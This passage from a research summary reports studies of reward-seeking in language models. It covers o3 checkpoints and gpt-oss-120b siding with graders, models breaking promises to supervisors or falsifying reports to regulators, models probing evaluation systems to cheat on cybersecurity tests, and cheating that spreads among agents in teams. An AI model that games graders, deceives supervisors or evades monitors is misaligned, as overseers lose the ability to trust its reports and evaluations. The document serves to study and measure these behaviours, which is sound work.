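To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training hadn't fully changed that.

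They then studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

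| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two conditions suggests that much of the model's honesty after further training depended on what it expected the grader to reward. In the honesty condition, broken promises fell from 24 to 9 percent, and an evaluator who saw only that condition would conclude that further training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

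The released o3 had further training, so the rates for these checkpoints don't describe a deployed product. The rise was smaller and less certain on some of the coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend. They could not rule out every difference between the sets of documents.

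Training on hacks seems to increase reward-seeking. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, notes that these results match Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had taken up hacking.

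Reward-seeking may be difficult to train away. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts how the grader will score its output, it earns the same reward as a model that aims to do the task itself, so GRPO does not favour either one. Repairing a verifier may then teach the model only that a particular hack no longer earns reward. The hack rate would fall whether the model had learned this or had learned to do the task, but a reward-seeking model could hack again wherever it expected a weaker check.

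Prompts can change the form of cheating without ending it. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, increasingly strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Even under the strictest prompt, eight of the 22 models passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, a prompt sometimes increased cheating. The models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation system, so a monitor that watched only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

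A model that behaves well alone may also behave differently in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

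The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Developers who plan to deploy a model in teams should therefore measure its hack rate while it can see other agents' work, including work that a reviewer has rejected for cheating.
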